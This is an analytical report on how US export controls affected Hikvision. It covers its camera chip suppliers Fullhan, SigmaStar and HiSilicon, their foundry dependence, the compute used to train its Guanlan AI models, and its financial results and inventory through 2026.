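Fullhan and SigmaStar have both applied to list in Hong Kong, and each presents itself as a world leader. SigmaStar says it was the largest provider of "vision AI SoCs" by shipments in 2024. In its first application, in 2025, Fullhan claimed to rank first by revenue in "smart vision processing chips". Both cite the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for these claims, but they chose different product categories.

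| Company | Category and measure | Year | Rank and share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigmaStar | Vision AI SoCs for all uses, by shipments | 2024 | 1st, 26.7% |
| SigmaStar | Vision AI SoCs for security, by shipments | 2024 | 1st, 41.2% |
| Fullhan | Smart vision processing chips, by revenue | 2024 | 1st, 21.3% |
| Fullhan | Smart vision processing chips, by revenue | 2025 | 2nd, 18.6% |
| Fullhan | Smart vision processing chips in cameras and similar devices, by shipments | 2025 | 1st, over 20% |

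The companies' own totals almost reverse the 2024 rankings. SigmaStar had revenue of 2.35 billion yuan that year and Fullhan had 1.79 billion, although Fullhan claimed first place by revenue. SigmaStar's 26.7% share of a market of 246 million chips comes to about 66 million, while Fullhan reports selling 76.7 million chips with AI functions that year. The categories must differ in what they include. Fullhan's covers simpler image processors for analogue cameras and cars as well as SoCs.

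The shares are therefore poor evidence of which company is ahead, and they cannot be compared with HiSilicon's earlier share of 60 or 70%. But they show that two designers with a combined share of about 42% at the end of 2020 had become very large suppliers.

SigmaStar's sales to Hikvision are much harder to trace than Fullhan's because 93% of SigmaStar's revenue in 2025 came through distributors. The company says it serves most of the world's ten largest security brands, which makes Hikvision a likely customer.

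### Where the chips are made

Chips designed in China may be made elsewhere. Fullhan's largest supplier is a Taiwanese foundry with shares listed in Taipei and New York, which could be either TSMC or its smaller competitor UMC. Fullhan became more dependent on this foundry in the years when Chinese customers were supposed to be making their supply chains safer. The foundry's share of Fullhan's spending on supplies rose from 36.5% in 2023 to 49.4% in 2025, when a Shanghai-based foundry received 11.4%.

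SigmaStar spreads its orders more widely but is in a similar position. Two Taiwanese foundries received 44% of its spending in 2025, and two Taiwanese makers of memory chips, which go into the same package as the processor, received another 28%. SigmaStar says its "dual-track" supply chain lets it use Chinese or foreign suppliers, depending on what the customer wants. But a six-year agreement with one of the Taiwanese foundries commits it to buying at least 90% of the capacity reserved for it, which suggests it is not preparing to leave that foundry.

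Surveillance chips do not generally need the newest manufacturing processes. SigmaStar says its security chips use mature processes. The most advanced process Fullhan mentions for a specific product is 12 nanometres, for a chip in smart glasses and other wearable cameras. The leading phone processors of 2025 used 3 nanometres. Chinese foundries can make chips on mature processes, so losing access to Taiwan would probably be less serious for cameras than for phones or AI servers.

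Fullhan cites an estimate that more than 50 other foundries could do the work at comparable prices and quality, but changing foundries would still be disruptive. SigmaStar adapts each chip's physical layout to the process of the foundry that makes it, so a change means new engineering and testing. Producing the wafers then takes three to five months. If BIS applied a rule to Hikvision like the one it applied to Huawei, the designers could have to change foundries for many chips at once, and a Chinese foundry using American machines would need a licence too.

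### Does Hikvision design its own camera chips?

There is no documented main camera processor (SoC) of Hikvision's own design. Some accounts say Hikvision replaced American parts with its own chips, but company documents support this only for other types of chip. Hikvision's thermal-imaging subsidiary, Hikmicro, designs infrared detectors, which are sensors that turn heat into an image and do not do the job of the SoC in an ordinary camera.

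Fullhan's prospectus suggests a different arrangement, in which Hikvision helps to decide what a chip should do and Fullhan designs it. Customer A, which sells more than 30,000 hardware products, joins in early so that it can reuse software and hardware across products. Fullhan has also built Customer A's image-quality preferences into its image-processing circuits. In 2024 and 2025 Fullhan paid Customer A about 14 million yuan in total, mostly for technical services, including the development of AI algorithms for Fullhan's chips.

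Hikvision's documented contribution to this close cooperation is specifications and algorithms, though any resulting chip could easily be mistaken for Hikvision's own. Hikvision also still buys close to a billion yuan's worth of chips a year from Fullhan, which would be odd if it had a full range of its own.

### HiSilicon's return and the American ban on its chips

HiSilicon returned to the surveillance chip market in 2023, when it began shipping newly made chips to customers, some of them Chinese, according to a Reuters report that TechNode summarised in September. Sources described the chips as Chinese-made. One person in the industry told Reuters that the chips were easier to make than smartphone processors and that HiSilicon's return could disrupt the market.

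The report names Hikvision as a past customer of HiSilicon but does not list it among the 2023 buyers. Hikvision had good reasons to buy again, since its engineers knew the chips and another supplier would push prices down further. It also had a reason to rely on HiSilicon less than before, because it had seen HiSilicon's production stop within four months.

In October 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted to stop approving new devices that contain components from Huawei, which owns HiSilicon, and other companies it lists as security risks. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States. The rule probably changes little for Hikvision's own brand, because the FCC had already largely stopped approving its new surveillance equipment in November 2022. It matters more to other manufacturers that sell in the United States and might have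 gone back to HiSilicon for a cheap chip.

The FCC's rule restricts what companies can sell in the United States. It does not stop a foundry from making HiSilicon's chips or HiSilicon from selling them to Hikvision, which can still put them in cameras for China and for any other country that allows them.

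## Server chips, AI models and the company's results, 2022 to 2026

Hikvision found new camera chips within a few years of losing HiSilicon as a supplier. The chips it used to train its AI models were much harder to replace, because training a large model takes far more computing power and much faster memory than running a finished one in a camera.

### Why training needs better chips

Suppose a program that detects people and cars needs 5 billion operations per frame. At 20 frames a second, it would need 100 billion operations a second, a tenth of the rating of HiSilicon's Hi3516DV300.

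For training, a common rule of thumb is six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and every token (a small unit of training data, such as part of a word or a patch of an image). A model with 1 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained on 1 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²¹ operations.

Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre GPU in 2022, can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A thousand A100s running at 40% of that speed would finish the computation in about 13 hours. SigmaStar's best camera SoC, running at its full rated speed of 3.2 trillion operations a second, would take about 59 years.

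Training also takes more memory than running the finished model. Running it requires little more than its parameters, which take up about 1 gigabyte at one byte each. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the GPU also stores the corrections it is making to each one. The GPU repeatedly moves all this data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, which sit idle if the memory is slow. Training GPUs therefore have expensive high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other GPUs, which a camera does not need.

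### The 2022 limits and "no impact"

In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. On 7 October BIS issued a general rule on exports of advanced chips to China.

Hikvision had been on the Entity List for three years by then, but the new rule still affected it. A GPU made in Taiwan could previously have fallen outside the EAR, as Ambarella's camera chips did, but BIS now extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips made abroad. The limits also applied to every buyer in China, so distributors and server makers there lost their legal supply of the same chips.

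In September an investor asked on the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's forum whether Hikvision would have any chips left for AI. Huang Fanghong replied that the news had "no impact on the company's business", according to the South China Morning Post. But Inspur, China's largest server maker, told investors it was discussing the situation with Nvidia.

Huang gave the reasons in Hikvision's investor call of 29 October 2022. Very few of the company's products contained GPUs. It used imported high-performance chips mainly for training and did not need a constant supply of new ones, so its existing stock was enough. Tasks such as reading number plates needed only modest computing power, which many Chinese chips could provide. When an investor asked how much Hikvision spent on high-performance chips each year, Huang said the need was limited but gave no figure.

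This is a plausible account of the company's position at the time. But Huang also said that the October rule would hold back China's whole AI industry in the medium and long term and no Chinese company could escape this, so "no impact" was a claim about current business. It also predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a race to train much larger models. A stock of GPUs sufficient for recognising number plates and faces might not have been enough for these larger models.

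### The Guanlan models

Hikvision's large models are called Guanlan, from a saying of the philosopher Mencius about watching the waves to understand water. In an investor call in October 2023, Huang described three layers:

- **Base models** learn from one kind of data, such as video, sound, X-ray images or signals from optical fibre, or from several kinds together.
- **Industry models** adapt these to a field such as transport, electricity or finance.
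- **Task models** adapt them further to one customer's problem, such as spotting a missing screw on an assembly line.

Most customers cannot install a huge model on their premises, so Hikvision shrinks it. Its engineers remove connections that contribute little (pruning), store the remaining numbers less precisely (quantisation) and train a small model to reproduce the output of a large one (distillation). The small model can then run on an ordinary specialised chip.

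Huang gave the same answer to the tighter American limits of October 2023. BIS had replaced its thresholds for computing speed and the speed of links between chips with thresholds for total processing performance and performance density, which also covered the slower GPUs that Nvidia had designed for China. Huang said China was now basically cut off from advanced computing chips, but that this did not really hinder Hikvision's current business, because the company sold hardly any computing power and its customers' devices ran the small models. That is convincing for the devices, but Hikvision still needs somewhere to train the large models from which it makes the small ones.

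Hikvision has limited how much AI model training it must do. In an April 2025 call, its chairman, Hu Yangzhong, said the company concentrated on models for sensing and for combining different kinds of data. He said its own language models were small and simple, and that where a product needed a stronger one, Hikvision could build in an open-source model from DeepSeek or another company. In that case, the model's developer has already done the most expensive part of the training on its own hardware.

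By 2026 the models were in many products. In its July 2026 investor call, Hikvision said it had sold more than 100,000 "text search" devices since March 2025. These let a user find recorded footage by typing a description. In its October 2026 call, the company described cameras that ran Guanlan models on board, including one that stops robot arms from colliding with things. It declined to publish revenue for its large-model products, saying the definition still needed work. Hu said large models had cut false alarms in perimeter security by 90% and missed items in X-ray screening by 75%, but did not describe the tests, so these reported gains are hard to judge.

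### What hardware trains and runs them

The imported stock that Huang described in 2022 is the best-documented training hardware. Hikvision had used Nvidia GPUs for years, including those in the DGX-1. Hikvision discussed Guanlan at length in the calls of October 2023, April 2025 and July 2026, but did not name the chips that trained it.

Hikvision probably still used its old stock of Nvidia chips for some of its AI work, at least in the first years. Given how many models it was building, those chips are unlikely to have been its only source of computing power by 2026, but this is a guess.

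Chinese processors had become a realistic alternative by then. In December 2026 China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model that it had trained on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to *国产大模型与自主算力基座加速适配* (2026), an article in the state-run Economic Information Daily. Hikvision could presumably train its smaller models on such chips if it could get enough of them, but the article does not mention Hikvision and so is not evidence that it has.

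A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing them by renting computing power from a foreign data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad to get a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies based in China access to a significant volume of computing power. There is no public evidence that Hikvision rented computing this way.

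More is known about the chips that run the finished models. Hikvision's 2022 and 2023 statements suggest that its devices use Chinese chips and ordinary specialised processors. The newest Chinese camera SoCs can run transformers, which is consistent with the company's statement that some of its cameras run large models, although it did not name the chips in those cameras either. It is less clear what replaced Intel's processors in its servers. In October 2022 Huang said that computers and servers built from Chinese parts, then a fast-growing government market, were not a core business for Hikvision. His remark does not suggest a wholesale move away from Intel by then.

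In March 2023 BIS also added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to the Entity List. The subsidiaries and the surveillance projects in the company's 2019 accounts are named after the same four counties and regional capital. In September 2025 BIS extended the list automatically to companies at least half owned by firms on it, but in November it suspended that rule for one year.

### Hikvision's results since 2018

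Any serious damage to Hikvision from the controls should show in its accounts. The figures below come from its annual and quarterly reports, including the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the report for the third quarter of 2026, *2026年三季度报告* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold.

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Gross margin |
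|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49.84 | 11.35 | 44.9% |
| 2019 | 57.66 | 12.41 | 46.0% |
| 2020 | 63.50 | 13.39 | 46.5% |
| 2021 | 81.42 | 16.80 | 44.3% |
| 2022 | 83.17 | 12.84 | 42.3% |
| 2023 | 89.34 | 14.11 | 44.4% |
| 2024 | 92.50 | 11.98 | 43.8% |
| 2025 | 92.51 | 14.20 | 45.4% (January to September) |
| January to September 2026 | 74.04 | 12.91 | 49.6% |

Hikvision's revenue grew 86% between 2018 and 2025, but profit grew only 25%. Profit rose every year from 2019 to 2021, then fell 24% in 2022, the first annual fall since the company went public in 2010. It fell again in 2024.

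The chip limits of October 2022 cannot explain most of that first fall. Profit was already down 31% in the third quarter, which ended a week before BIS issued its rule. Huang blamed China's Covid restrictions, which delayed projects, and weak demand at a time when the company had been hiring. Sales to small and medium-sized businesses in China dropped by 21% in that quarter. Gross margin also fell, partly because Hikvision had begun to count freight as a cost of sales, which lowered the margin by about 0.7 percentage points.

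Several other things move these figures:

- **Public spending in China.** Revenue from Hikvision's public-service customers, such as police forces and traffic authorities, fell by 12% in 2024 to 13.5 billion yuan as governments cut investment.
- **Sales bans abroad.** Hikvision cannot get approval for new products in the United States, which brought in less than 1% of its revenue by April 2025. Hu said American sanctions had also made it give up large projects in some other countries and sell only through distributors there.
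- **Exchange rates.** The yuan rose in the first half of 2026, and the resulting swing from currency gains to losses cost Hikvision about 1.2 billion yuan compared with a year earlier.

Despite that swing, the first half of 2026 was one of Hikvision's best in a decade. Revenue rose by 12% to 46.8 billion yuan and profit by 40% to 7.9 billion. About half of the extra profit came from newer businesses such as robotics, thermal imaging and data storage. The company also credited less price competition and its decision to cut weak product lines. Part of the higher margin came from selling parts it had bought before prices rose, though the company said the currency losses roughly cancelled out this gain.

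This evidence does not show that the controls were harmless, because Hikvision might have grown faster without them. Whether it would have cannot be determined from its own accounts. Dahua is the obvious company to compare it with, but BIS listed both on the same day, so the comparison does not show how Hikvision would have done without the controls.

### The inventory rise of 2026

Hikvision's inventory rose from 20.5 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 29.5 billion at the end of June 2026, and to 33.3 billion by the end of September. The 44% rise in the first half looks much like the one in 2019, when inventory grew by 50% in six months as the company prepared for the Entity List. Cash from operations fell by 47% in the first nine months of 2026, and Hikvision again attributed the fall to stocking up.

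This time Hikvision gave a different reason for building up stocks. Memory and storage prices had soared since September 2025 because AI data centres were buying so much of both. The increases then spread to power supplies and simple electronic parts, some of which ran short. Hikvision said large companies across the electronics industry were stockpiling for the same reason.

This explanation is credible because the timing fits the price rises and Hikvision had little reason to hide a fear of sanctions. In October 2022 it had openly cited the American rules to explain why it kept large stocks. Some of that caution may remain, since its 2024 report still listed supply-chain disruption by foreign governments as a risk. Anyone who saw only the total could easily mistake the 2026 increase for preparation for more export controls.

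Higher prices also distort the total. If a part costs 50% more than before, 50% more inventory by value can mean exactly the same number of parts. At the rate of costs in the first nine months, the September stock would have lasted

33.3 ÷ 37.3 × 273 days ≈ 244 days,

compared with about 107 days in September 2019. Because that calculation divides new purchases at high prices by sales of parts bought partly at lower ones, it probably overstates how long the stock would last. As in 2019, the total also does not show how many of the parts were American.

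### Do the controls work?

Comparing many affected firms with unaffected ones is a better test than looking at one company's results. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American suppliers. After the controls, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced them with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

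This is good evidence that the controls cost American suppliers money, but it does not measure how well the controls achieved their purpose of holding back the Chinese companies.

Gong Chao, a researcher at Tongji University in Shanghai, thinks Chinese industry is gaining from the effort to do without American chips. Gong told the Economic Information Daily that Chinese companies were starting to set standards for AI software that does not depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Gong said this mattered more in the long run than leading in a single product. Hu Jun of Sun Yat-sen University added that China could now develop, train and use large language models entirely with its own technology, and that its home market was big enough to pay for further improvement.

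The article reports a test by the Chinese company MiniMax in which its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT had roughly three times the throughput of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300, although the Huawei chip has 13% of the Nvidia chip's computing power. Because the test used a different model on each chip, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the hardware. China Telecom's training run is better evidence of what Chinese chips can do, since the company trained a large model on them.

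The counterargument is that the controls make AI slower and more expensive to develop in China, especially at the top end. Hu Jun conceded that China still needed to improve its advanced chip manufacturing and its coordination of large chip clusters. Other experts in the article warned that adapting models to Chinese hardware could slow their development and raise training costs for some time, and that Chinese chips were in limited supply. Huang Fanghong had made much the same argument about China's AI industry in 2022 and 2023, even though it would have been easier to reassure investors.

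Huang also said in October 2022 that adapting to American pressure was one reason Hikvision's research spending had grown so quickly. That spending rose from 9.5% of revenue in 2019 to 12.8% in 2024. On 2024 revenue, the difference is about 3 billion yuan, or a quarter of that year's profit. This is an upper limit on the cost of adapting, because the money also paid for new sensors and AI models, and disappointing sales pushed the percentage up.
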